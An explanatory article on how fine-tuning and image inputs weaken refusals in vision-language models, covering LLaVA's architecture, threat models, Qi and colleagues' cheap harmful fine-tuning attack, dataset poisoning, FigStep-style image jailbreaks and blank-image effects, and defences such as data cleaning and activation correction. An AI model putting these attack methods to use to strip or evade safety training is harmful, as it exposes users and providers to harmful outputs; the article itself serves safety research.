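# Harmful fine-tuning of vision-language models

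## What is harmful fine-tuning of a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can give it a photograph of a rash or a street sign and ask about it. Developers usually build one from a text-only model, called the base language model. That model has often gone through safety alignment, which trains it to refuse harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that weakens those refusals. A saboteur may assemble such data on purpose, but a company may also do similar damage by accident if it trains the model on customer photographs that nobody has checked.

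Researchers first studied harmful fine-tuning in text-only models. Images complicate the problem because a vision-language model has more parts that training can change, and because the harm in a training example can come from the image, the text, or the combination of the two.

### From a photograph to an answer

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into a set of vectors. A small layer called the projector converts those vectors into inputs the language model can process. The language model then produces the answer.

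*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open model of this kind, LLaVA. In one of its training examples, a photograph of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park comes with a question about the type of vehicle shown. The path from that photograph to an answer is easiest to follow in LLaVA-1.5, an improved version that the same group described a few months later in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and that safety researchers have used heavily since. It combines a vision encoder called CLIP, a two-layer projector and a chat model named Vicuna, which serves as the base language model.

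The software first pads the photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP divides the square into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The projector maps each vector to one of 4,096 numbers, the length that the smaller Vicuna uses for a token (a word or part of one). *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, gives these dimensions. The language model's lookup table converts the question into vectors of the same length, and the software joins the two sets into one sequence. The language model then computes a probability for each possible next token, as it does with any text, adds a token to the sequence and repeats until it has produced an answer such as "The image features a black sport utility vehicle."

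Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole path in three short formulas. For an image $x$ and a question $q$,

$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

where $E$ is the vision encoder, $P$ the projector, $f$ the language model and $a$ the answer; $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the question's vectors, and the square brackets for joining the two sequences. The image vectors go in as if they were word vectors. They do not resemble word vectors much, though. In the model that Lee and colleagues built, the average image vector and the average text vector had a cosine similarity of 0.02 at the input (1 would mean the same direction), and of 0.91 by layer 77 of the language model. So whether a refusal learned from text also works on a picture is something to test, and one cannot assume it.

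### Which parts training changes

A training example for such a model consists of an image, a question and a target answer. Training adjusts the weights that the developer has not frozen, making the target answer more probable given the image and the question. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

LLaVA's training had two stages, and the encoder stayed frozen in both. The first stage trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-text pairs. The second stage was visual instruction tuning, which means training on images paired with questions and answers so that a language model learns to use images. This stage trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote the answers in those examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. LLaVA-1.5 has the same two stages, with 558,000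 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second.

Later training recipes unfreeze more of the model. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) describes a common three-stage sequence that trains the projector alone, then the projector and language model, then everything. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that all three parts of Qwen2.5-VL, a popular open model from Alibaba, are trainable from the second stage on. Lee and colleagues describe joint training of the encoder and language model as the usual practice today, but they instead trained a projector of 50 million parameters and left a language model of 743 billion unchanged. The resulting system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, compared with 42.3% when it got the questions without the images.

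Whether developers freeze or train the language model during visual training matters for safety because refusals depend on that model's weights. If the model is frozen, visual training can change only its inputs, but otherwise it can change every weight that safety alignment set, using data that may contain no refusals. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, attribute the loss of safety during visual tuning to the model forgetting its alignment in this way, and report that the loss gets worse as developers tune a larger share of the parameters.

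Many developers take a middle course, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$. The rank, $r$, sets how many weights there are to train. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. *OnceSelect*'s experiments with LLaVA use rank 128. At that rank, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix keeps its 16.8 million weights frozen and gains about one million trainable ones. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on a subset of GPT-3's matrices, which shrank the file of trained weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

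LoRA freezes the original weights and limits the form of the change, but it does not protect the model's refusals. The added product takes part in every computation, and a developer can merge it permanently into $W_0$. Much of the research on harmful fine-tuning uses LoRA throughout.

### Changing the weights, changing the input

A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from a model without changing its weights. The attack can be in the text or the image. In a jailbreak method called FigStep, for instance, the attacker writes the harmful request in an image and sends it with harmless-looking text. Because the weights stay the same, a jailbreak affects only the conversation where it is used.

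Harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself. The model may then comply with a plainly worded harmful request from anyone, and a filter that looks for strange phrasing or doctored images will not catch such a request. The literature does not clearly distinguish harmful fine-tuning from jailbreaking. Several papers call a fine-tuned model "jailbroken", and a recent survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lists retraining on a small amount of corrupted data among jailbreak attacks.

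For both kinds of attack, researchers report an attack success rate. Depending on the scoring method, this is either the percentage of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse or the percentage that it answers harmfully. Researchers disagree about which method to use.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made harmful fine-tuning a subject of its own with an experiment that involved almost no images. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model, on 10 harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests, from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies graded most harmful rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after it, and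 to 91.8% when the model was trained on 100 examples.

Fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10 harmful examples, with five updates to its weights, raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning on 50 examples raised the rate to 80.3%. None of the training requests appeared in the test, so the models had learned a general tendency to comply. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety alignment had changed these models only superficially.

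In the same paper, Qi and colleagues also trained models on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it. One pass over Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. They also joined Llama-2 to a CLIP encoder and trained it on LLaVA's visual instruction data, which raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%. This was the largest rise among the three harmless datasets they tried on Llama-2, but it is weak evidence about the effect of images, because the visual data also differed from the text data in many other ways.

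These numbers are for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions. Most later studies follow the same method as this experiment. They fine-tune a model on a small harmful dataset with a standard training run, then test it on requests that were not in the training data.

### Who controls what

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned this set-up into a threat model, a statement of who can do what. In it, a customer uploads a dataset to a company that trains models on request. A share $p$ of the examples, called the harmful ratio, is harmful, and the rest are normal. For example, a dataset of 1,000 examples with $p = 0.1$ has 100 harmful ones.

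The customer chooses the training data but does not control the training algorithm or its settings. The provider controls both, and may also filter or alter the data. It wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests and to do the customer's task as well as it would have without any defence, but these goals can conflict. Repeating the full safety alignment after each fine-tuning job would be expensive and could spoil the customization that the customer paid for.

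Huang and colleagues think careless customers are more common than hostile ones. They imagine an odd kind of hostile customer, who breaks the model to get harmful answers from the provider's own servers and make the provider liable.

In their demonstration, they aligned a version of Llama-2 themselves and then fine-tuned it to classify short texts by sentiment, using data that included a varying share $p$ of harmful examples. The model gave more harmful answers as $p$ increased. Its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

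The threat model also includes the case $p = 0$, in which no example is harmful. Huang and colleagues found that training on the sentiment data alone barely affected their model's harmfulness, whereas Qi and colleagues found that harmless data clearly reduced safety. The experiments used different tasks and settings. Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) partly because it kept harmful answers down. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. A model can therefore become less safe even when its training data is harmless, and whoever chooses the settings is partly responsible.

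The ratio also leaves out the size of the dataset. Qi and colleagues' ten examples were all harmful, so $p$ was 1, while ten such examples among a million would give a $p$ of 0.00001. The division of control applies only when the provider keeps the weights private. When a company publishes them, as Meta did with Llama-2, anyone who downloads the model chooses both the data and the settings.

Harmful data, or data that merely does harm, can reach a vision-language model by three routes.

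**The developer's own visual training** involves no attacker. A developer teaches an aligned language model to use images, and the model loses some of its refusals in the process. Zong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in finished vision-language models. The harmful ratio may be zero, or the developer may not know it.

On October 1, 2024, OpenAI began letting developers upload images to fine-tune GPT-4o, as it announced in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024). Its *Vision fine-tuning* guide allows up to 50,000 examples with images per training file. OpenAI scans the images before training and drops those that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. After training, it tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. OpenAI is now closing the service. New organizations lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing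 customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other companies still let customers fine-tune models on their own images. Together AI offers this for several of Alibaba's Qwen models (*Vision fine-tuning*), Google Cloud for Gemini (*Image tuning*), and Thinking Machines for Qwen3-VL (*Tinker*).

Poisoning means planting a small number of corrupted examples in a training set that someone else will use. The attacker needs neither an account with the provider nor access to the model. Developers of vision-language models are exposed because they rely heavily on public collections; all of the roughly 1.2 million examples used to train LLaVA-1.5 came from such sources. Lee and colleagues, who drew on 13 public collections, recorded a checksum for every image. The checksums would reveal whether an image was later swapped, but not whether it was already corrupted when they collected it.

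### Where the harm can sit

A reviewer can find $p$ for a text-only dataset by reading the examples and counting the harmful ones. Harmful image-text pairs are harder to count because the harm can be in any of four places. The examples below are deliberately mild.

| Where the harm sits | Image | Question |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | A park bench | What is a cruel nickname for a boy in my class? |
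| In the image | A handwritten note asking how to cheat in a spelling test | Can you answer the question in the picture? |
| In both | A crib sheet taped inside a sleeve | How do I stop the teacher from noticing this? |
| Only in the combination | A burning shed | Where could I warm my hands? |

A reviewer who saw only the text would catch the nickname and the crib sheet but miss the note about the spelling test, which appears only in the picture. In the shed example, the photograph and the question each seem harmless alone, but an answer that sends the person over to the flames could get them hurt. Li and colleagues call such dangers "fused safety risks" and consider them harder to detect, because they arise deeper in the model, where it combines the two inputs. Two teams could also report different values of $p$ for the same dataset if one judged the images and text separately and the other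 judged them together.

Whether an example is harmful depends as much on the target answer as on the prompt. If the answer to the question about the shed is to keep well back and call the fire brigade, training on that example teaches caution, and it belongs in a safety dataset. If the answer is "right beside it", the same photograph and question make a harmful example.

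## Does ordinary visual training weaken a language model's safety?

In most published comparisons, ordinary visual training weakens a language model's safety, even though no attacker is involved. The finished model complies with harmful requests more often than its base language model does, including text-only requests. The size of the loss depends heavily on the base language model and the test, and one comparison of a popular model with its base found no loss on text.

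### The same text, before and after

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared three open vision-language models with their base language models, giving each pair the same text prompts. The prompts had no images, so a difference in the answers points to the training. Two of the models were LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each built on a Vicuna of the same size. The third was MiniGPT-v2, whose developers had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA. The vision encoder stayed frozen in all three.

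Zong and colleagues took the harmful requests from two test sets. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions, which they sent first unchanged and then with a suffix telling the model to open its answer by agreeing. XSTest has 200 unsafe questions that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). They counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse. A high number is bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

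| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Every rate rose after visual training. On plain AdvBench requests the increase was small in absolute terms, from about 16 of 500 answered by Vicuna to about 32 by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The increase was larger on XSTest's unsafe questions, where Vicuna answered 19 of 200 and the same LLaVA model answered 53. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA still refused nearly all plain requests, but the adversarial suffix worked on it about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time on Vicuna. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every plain AdvBench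 request, but after visual training turned it into MiniGPT-v2, it answered nearly one in five.

The models also became less prone to over-refusal (last column). Visual training seems to have made them more likely to answer requests in general, harmful or not. Zong and colleagues describe this as forgetting, and their helpfulness tests offer some support. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.5%, compared with 48.6% for Vicuna. On AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, the two scored almost the same. A developer who only chatted with the new model could have missed the losses in both safety and knowledge.

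### How solid is the difference?

Searching for refusal phrases counts any reply without one as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless or refuses in unfamiliar words. Zong and colleagues therefore scored the answers again with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and some of the differences shrank or vanished. With the suffix, Llama Guard classified 80.96% of Vicuna-7B's answers and 81.15% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's as unsafe. On plain requests, the rates for the 13-billion-parameter models differed by about one request in 500 (0.19% and 0.38%), and on XSTest's unsafe questions both rates were 1%.

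Other differences remained when Llama Guard replaced the phrase search as the scorer. MiniGPT-v2 still answered 12.50% of plain requests harmfully, compared with 2.12% for Llama-2. On unsafe XSTest questions, the rate was 11% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.5% for Vicuna. The suffix also still worked much better on the larger LLaVA than on its base model. Llama Guard also makes mistakes. For example, it rated a glowing fake product review, written by a model on request, as safe. Because of such mistakes, Zong and colleagues preferred the phrase search as their main measure.

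In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) put 40 questions on prohibited subjects to three vision-language models and their base language models, then repeated them with four jailbreak prompts. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave 6% more harmful answers than its base model, Vicuna, on the plain questions and 27.5% more with the jailbreaks. Vision-language models from the Qwen and InternLM families also gave more harmful answers than their bases. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand, so the rise is not just a product of keyword scoring. But they attached a blank or relevant image to every prompt they gave a vision-language model, so their figures combine the effects of the training and the image. Guo and colleagues (2024) object to attributing to the training an effect that the image may have caused.

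The main contrary result comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. They wrote 750 harmful instructions about subjects such as theft and animal abuse, and used a classifier to judge the answers. On text alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 26.13% of them, compared with 28.93% for its base model, Vicuna-7B, so visual training had apparently made the model slightly safer. This may be partly because Vicuna was already bad at refusing these requests. Their results with Llama-2 as the base model agree with those of Zong and colleagues. The rate of harmful answers on text rose from 0.13% in Llama-2 to 8.67% in MiniGPT-v2.

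Their data also include MiniGPT-4, an earlier relative of MiniGPT-v2 that keeps its language model frozen. On text with no image, it should behave exactly like Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet it gave harmful answers 2.80% of the time, about 20 more in 750 than the base model gave. Visual training cannot have caused this, because the language model's weights were the same. Something else in the set-up must have differed, perhaps the wording that the software adds around a request. A gap of two or three points between a vision-language model and its base may therefore mean very little. This applies to LLaVA's small improvement here, and arguably to the three-point rise that Zong and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B on plain AdvBench requests, but not to a rise of 17 or 19 points.

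Some developers design their models to avoid this problem on text prompts. According to *PolyJailbreak* (2025), Meta built Llama 3.2-Vision by inserting new trainable layers between the frozen blocks of the language model. When a prompt contains no image, these layers pass the text through unchanged, so the model answers as the original language model would. In the same paper's tests on identical text, attacks succeeded markedly more often against LLaVA than against Vicuna. LLaVA also paid less attention to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message.

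### 247 harmful examples

Zong and colleagues suspected that the training data might contain harmful examples, because language models had written much of it. LLaVA-1.5's data, for instance, include conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and MiniGPT-v2's include a set of machine-written instructions. When the researchers ran Llama Guard over LLaVA's training set, it flagged 247 examples, including sexual role play, insults aimed at religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts in several languages. Several of the examples printed in the paper are text-only chats, so some of the harm in this visual training had nothing to do with images.

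Among the 665,000 or so examples in LLaVA-1.5's second training stage, that is a harmful ratio of

$$p = \frac{247}{665{,}000} \approx 0.00037$$

or 0.037%, about one example in 2,700. The true figure is probably higher, since Llama Guard overlooks some harmful text. Even so, a reviewer who read a thousand examples at random would more likely than not have seen none of the 247.

Zong and colleagues then retrained LLaVA-1.5 without the flagged examples, once with full fine-tuning, which updates all the language model's weights, and once with LoRA. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The scores in the last column come from Llama Guard, and the others come from the phrase search.

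| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | AdvBench, plain (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 2.50 |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 6.92 |
| The same, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 9.42 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 12.40 |
| The same, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 8.80 |

Measured by the phrase search, cleaning undid about a fifth of the damage to the fully fine-tuned model on plain requests, a quarter on XSTest and a little over half on requests with the suffix. But the improvement on plain requests was only three or four requests out of 500, and Llama Guard scored the cleaned model as worse than the original on the same requests. The evidence that cleaning helps is therefore mixed for full fine-tuning. It is more consistent for LoRA, where all four scores improved.

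The 13-billion-parameter model recovered more. With full fine-tuning on cleaned data, its rate on unsafe XSTest questions fell from 10% to 6.5%, close to Vicuna's 5.5%. With the suffix, it fell from 74.23% to 63.46%, still well above Vicuna's 49.81%. Zong and colleagues concluded that removing harmful data only partly restores safety, and then added safety examples to the training from a dataset they called VLGuard.

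The remaining damage may have come from harmful examples that Llama Guard missed, or harmless training may weaken refusals by itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the second explanation with a stricter filter in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024). They checked the questions and answers in LLaVA's data with a newer version of Llama Guard, checked the images with a detector for explicit pictures, and discarded any example that failed either check. Then they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the rest.

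The model's attack success rate on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, accounts for most of that average, and the rate there went from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, the other text-only test, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The rate, measured every 400 training steps, climbed as training went on. Some harmful examples may have passed the text and image filters, but they are unlikely to explain all of an increase this large.

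Lee, Kim and colleagues found little change in the model's other language abilities, whereas Zong and colleagues found a fall on MMLU. If refusals can disappear while the rest of the model stays much the same, general forgetting is not a sufficient explanation. To look for a more specific one, Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on harmful questions before and after visual training, layer by layer. Earlier research on text-only models had identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for recognising and refusing such questions. In those layers, the cosine similarity between the old and new activity had dropped to about 0.5.

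Later layers had changed even more, dropping to about 0.2, so the drop alone is weak evidence. Lee, Kim and colleagues got better evidence by freezing layers during visual training. When they froze the layers linked to refusal, the model lost less of its safety and could still use images. Freezing layers 15 to 31 gave no such protection, although those layers had changed the most. Freezing the refusal layers helped mainly with harmful text requests, and only modestly with harmful requests that included images. It seems to matter which weights visual training changes, at least for refusals of text requests.

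### Does LoRA do more damage than full fine-tuning?

Zong and colleagues found that LoRA weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did, contrary to the claim in the survey by Ye and colleagues that more trained weights mean more damage. Before cleaning, the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 10.62% of plain AdvBench requests, and the fully fine-tuned version answered 6.45%. By the phrase search, LoRA was also worse on requests with the suffix and on XSTest's unsafe questions, at both model sizes.

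The disagreement mostly disappears once one checks what each claim rests on. For theirs, Ye and colleagues cite Li, Guo and colleagues, who tested the two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without images:

| Prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.13 | 26.67 |
| Text and a blank image | 54.13 | 51.73 |
| Text and a harmful image | 68.13 | 62.80 |

On text-only prompts, LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning by about four requests in 750, which is no real difference. Full fine-tuning was worse only when the prompt included an image. Zong and colleagues compared the two methods without images, so both sets of results can be right. The survey's general statement goes further than its source supports.

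Li, Guo and colleagues also compared MiniGPT-4, whose language model is frozen, with MiniGPT-v2, whose language model is tuned with LoRA. When shown harmful images, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 23.47% of requests and MiniGPT-v2 to 43.87%. This is consistent with the idea that freezing the language model is safer, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of trained weights, because the two systems also differ in design and training data.

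Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA did worse in their tests because it learns more readily than full fine-tuning from a small amount of data, and so picked up more from the few harmful examples in the set. Retraining on the cleaned data was a fair test of this idea. LoRA still trained the same number of weights, so if that number had caused the gap, the gap should have remained. On plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank from 4.17 points to 0.19. Llama Guard's scores changed in the same way, with LoRA ending up slightly ahead of full fine-tuning. But on XSTest's unsafe questions, the larger LoRA model remained four points worse by the phrase search, a difference of eight questions.

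The learning rate may also be part of the explanation. In their later safety training of LLaVA, Zong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, a twenty-fold difference, and developers commonly set LoRA's rate higher. If the rates in LLaVA's original training differed similarly, each harmful example would have changed the LoRA weights more, which would fit Qi and colleagues' results on learning rates in text-only models. Varying the learning rate and the number of trained weights separately could settle this, but Zong and colleagues compared only the standard recipes.

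The number of weights trained may matter more when all the data are harmful. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found more misalignment at higher LoRA ranks in a deliberate attack on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. In ordinary visual training, developers have no good reason to expect LoRA to protect refusals.

### Fine-tuning newer models on harmless data

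Results from Vicuna, Llama-2, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 may not carry over to newer models. All four date from 2023, and a newer model may have had safety training that included images. Zong and colleagues also measured the effect of building a vision-language model from a text-only one, whereas a customer today usually starts with a finished vision-language model and fine-tunes it on images from one line of work. Few studies cover harmless fine-tuning of newer vision-language models, and the one closest to this situation concerns medicine.

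In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested Lingshu-7B, a medical model fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lingshu was better than its base at medical tasks but scored lower on both general and medical safety. It responded unsafely to 52.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, and to 39.8% of those in MedSafetyBench, which covers requests that would violate the American Medical Association's ethical principles. When the researchers used FigStep to write the requests inside images, these rates rose to 76.3% and 65.3%. A second medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, responded unsafely to 70.5% of the HarmBench requests and 52.0% of the MedSafetyBench requests in plain text.

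Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model forgetting its safety alignment during medical training, and suggest that this happens even with harmless data. Their evidence that harmless data has this effect is weaker than Lee, Kim and colleagues', because they tested models that other groups had already trained and so could not filter the medical examples or change one training setting at a time. The comparison shows that a newer model can be less safe after specialist training than before, but not which part of the training was responsible.

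Medical fine-tuning has affected the safety of text-only models to very different degrees. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two medical versions on high-risk medical requests. On a measure of unsafe responses, the original model scored 1.6, a medical version called UltraMedical scored 61.2, and the other medical version scored 4.8. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score rose from 20.7 to 26.9 after medical fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the training objective matters as well as the subject of the data. A company could therefore learn little about its own model's safety from another medical model that had stayed safe.

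Training a vision-language model to reason step by step is another kind of fine-tuning with no harmful purpose. *Think in Safety* (2025) found that most models trained this way were easier to jailbreak than their base models, with attack success rates about 11.5% higher on average. However, they did better than their base models on a test of safety awareness, and they tended to identify unsafe details in the image and text during their long reasoning.

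*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how harmless fine-tuning damages safety in audio models. No comparable study appears to exist for vision-language models fine-tuned on documents or charts, although reading invoices, forms and graphs is an obvious use for commercial fine-tuning services. A customer who fine-tunes a model on scanned invoices would have to test it before and after training to find out how many refusals it loses.

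## Is the training to blame, or the image in the prompt?

Most of the comparisons above used text-only requests, before and after visual training. Users also send images, and an image in the prompt may weaken refusals that training has left intact. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that vision-language models are easy to jailbreak because they accept images, and that forgetting during fine-tuning has little to do with it. They call the image input the "true cause" in their introduction, but "one tentative explanation" in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version.

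An image in the prompt greatly weakens refusals in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, but training does damage of its own. In several newer models, an image makes little difference or even leads to more refusals.

### The plots and the attention weights

Guo and colleagues used VLGuard, a safety dataset by Zong and colleagues, because it pairs each harmless image with two instructions, one harmful and one harmless. They tested three vision-language models, built on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3. For each, they gave the instructions as text alone to the original language model, then as text alone to the language model after its visual training, and finally to the trained model together with the image.

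Guo and colleagues averaged the last layer's token vectors into one vector per prompt, then plotted the prompts as dots using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. In the base models' plots, a clear boundary separated harmful from harmless instructions, and most of it remained after visual training. When the image was added, the two sets of dots lay on top of each other. Guo and colleagues concluded that the image had removed the model's ability to tell harmful and harmless instructions apart.

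The averaging may explain the overlap, however. For the text runs, Guo and colleagues averaged over the text tokens, but for the run with images they averaged over the text and image tokens together. In LLaVA-1.5, the 576 image tokens come before the question. The language model computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the image vectors are the same whichever question follows. Suppose a harmful and a harmless question about one image each have $n$ tokens, with average vectors $\bar t_h$ and $\bar t_s$. The averages for the two whole prompts then differ by

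$$\bar v_h - \bar v_s = \frac{n}{576 + n}\,(\bar t_h - \bar t_s)$$

For a 24-token question, the fraction is 0.04, so the difference shrinks to 0.04 of its original size, while differences between images stay almost as large as before. The two dots would be in nearly the same place even if the model recognised every harmful instruction.

A t-SNE plot is weak evidence about refusal. Two groups of dots can separate because the prompts differ in subject or wording, a difference the model may not use when it answers. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the original vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. The width of a gap means little because it changes with t-SNE's settings. The plots also don't show which prompts the model refused. A boundary that survives training is therefore compatible with a large loss of refusals, such as the one Lee, Kim and colleagues measured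 on text when they trained Llama-2 on filtered visual data.

Guo and colleagues also wanted to know why models give harmful responses even to harmless instructions. For example, Qwen2-VL sometimes produced a hateful caption when asked to describe a picture. They looked at attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. With harmless instructions, the models gave more attention to harmful images than to harmless ones. When the image stayed the same, harmful and harmless instructions produced almost identical attention to it, so the extra attention seems to depend on the image.

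But more attention to a dangerous image doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, because the model must also recognize the danger before it can refuse for that reason. The harmful and harmless images may also differ in other ways, such as how much text they contain. This comparison leaves out the base language model, so it cannot show whether training did any damage.

### What a blank image does

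A more direct test is to ask the same question with and without an image. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless photographs. The questions make sense without the photographs, so the researchers could drop the photograph, describe it in a caption, blur it with random noise or replace it with a blank image. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged unsafe for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and for ShareGPT4V, another vision-language model built on Vicuna.

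| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Question and caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Question and blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Question and noisy image | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |
| Question and photograph | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |

A blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate by 55 points, almost as much as the photograph did, while a caption describing much of the photograph's content raised it by less than four points. So most of the effect comes from the presence of an image rather than its content. The effect was smaller on a second set, of 330 jailbreak prompts, where a blank image raised the model's rate from 12.73% with text alone to 23.94%.

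Liu, Shang and colleagues describe the text-only results as a test of the base language model, but they appear to have used the language model inside the finished vision-language model, after its visual training. If so, the weights are the same in every row of the table, which makes the table good evidence about the effect of images in the prompt but no evidence about the effect of visual training.

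Their explanation is that developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately, so image inputs put the language model into internal states that its safety alignment never covered. They took the vector for the last input token, which the model uses to begin its answer, and plotted it with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Prompts with images formed one group and prompts without images formed another. This separation is unsurprising, and it does not show that the distance between the groups causes harmful answers.

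A better test is to undo the shift and see whether the refusals return. Liu, Shang and colleagues do this while the model runs, without retraining it, in a method they call CMRM. Write $h(x, i)$ for the internal vector produced by question $x$ with image $i$, $h(x)$ for the vector without an image, and $i_0$ for a meaningless image. The corrected vector is

$$h^* = h(x, i) + \alpha\,[\,h(x) - h(x, i_0)\,]$$

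The bracketed term reverses what a meaningless image does to the vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. (A later formula in the paper subtracts this term, which looks like a sign error.) The researchers either computed the term for each prompt or used a single direction per layer, estimated from a separate set of examples.

Computing a new correction for each prompt cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, and using the single direction cut it to 5.41%. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 of the 32 left 16.94% of answers unsafe. The model's score on ScienceQA, a test of school science, dropped by about two points. Doubling the correction's strength pushed the vectors so far that the model malfunctioned.

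For blank images, this success follows partly from the formula. If the image in the prompt is the same blank one used for the correction and $\alpha$ is 1, the formula reduces to $h^* = h(x)$, the text-only vector. The result with real photographs is more informative because the correction keeps whatever is particular to the photograph. That result is good evidence that the shift helps cause the harmful answers, at least in these three related models.

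### Does the model fail to see the harm, or fail to refuse?

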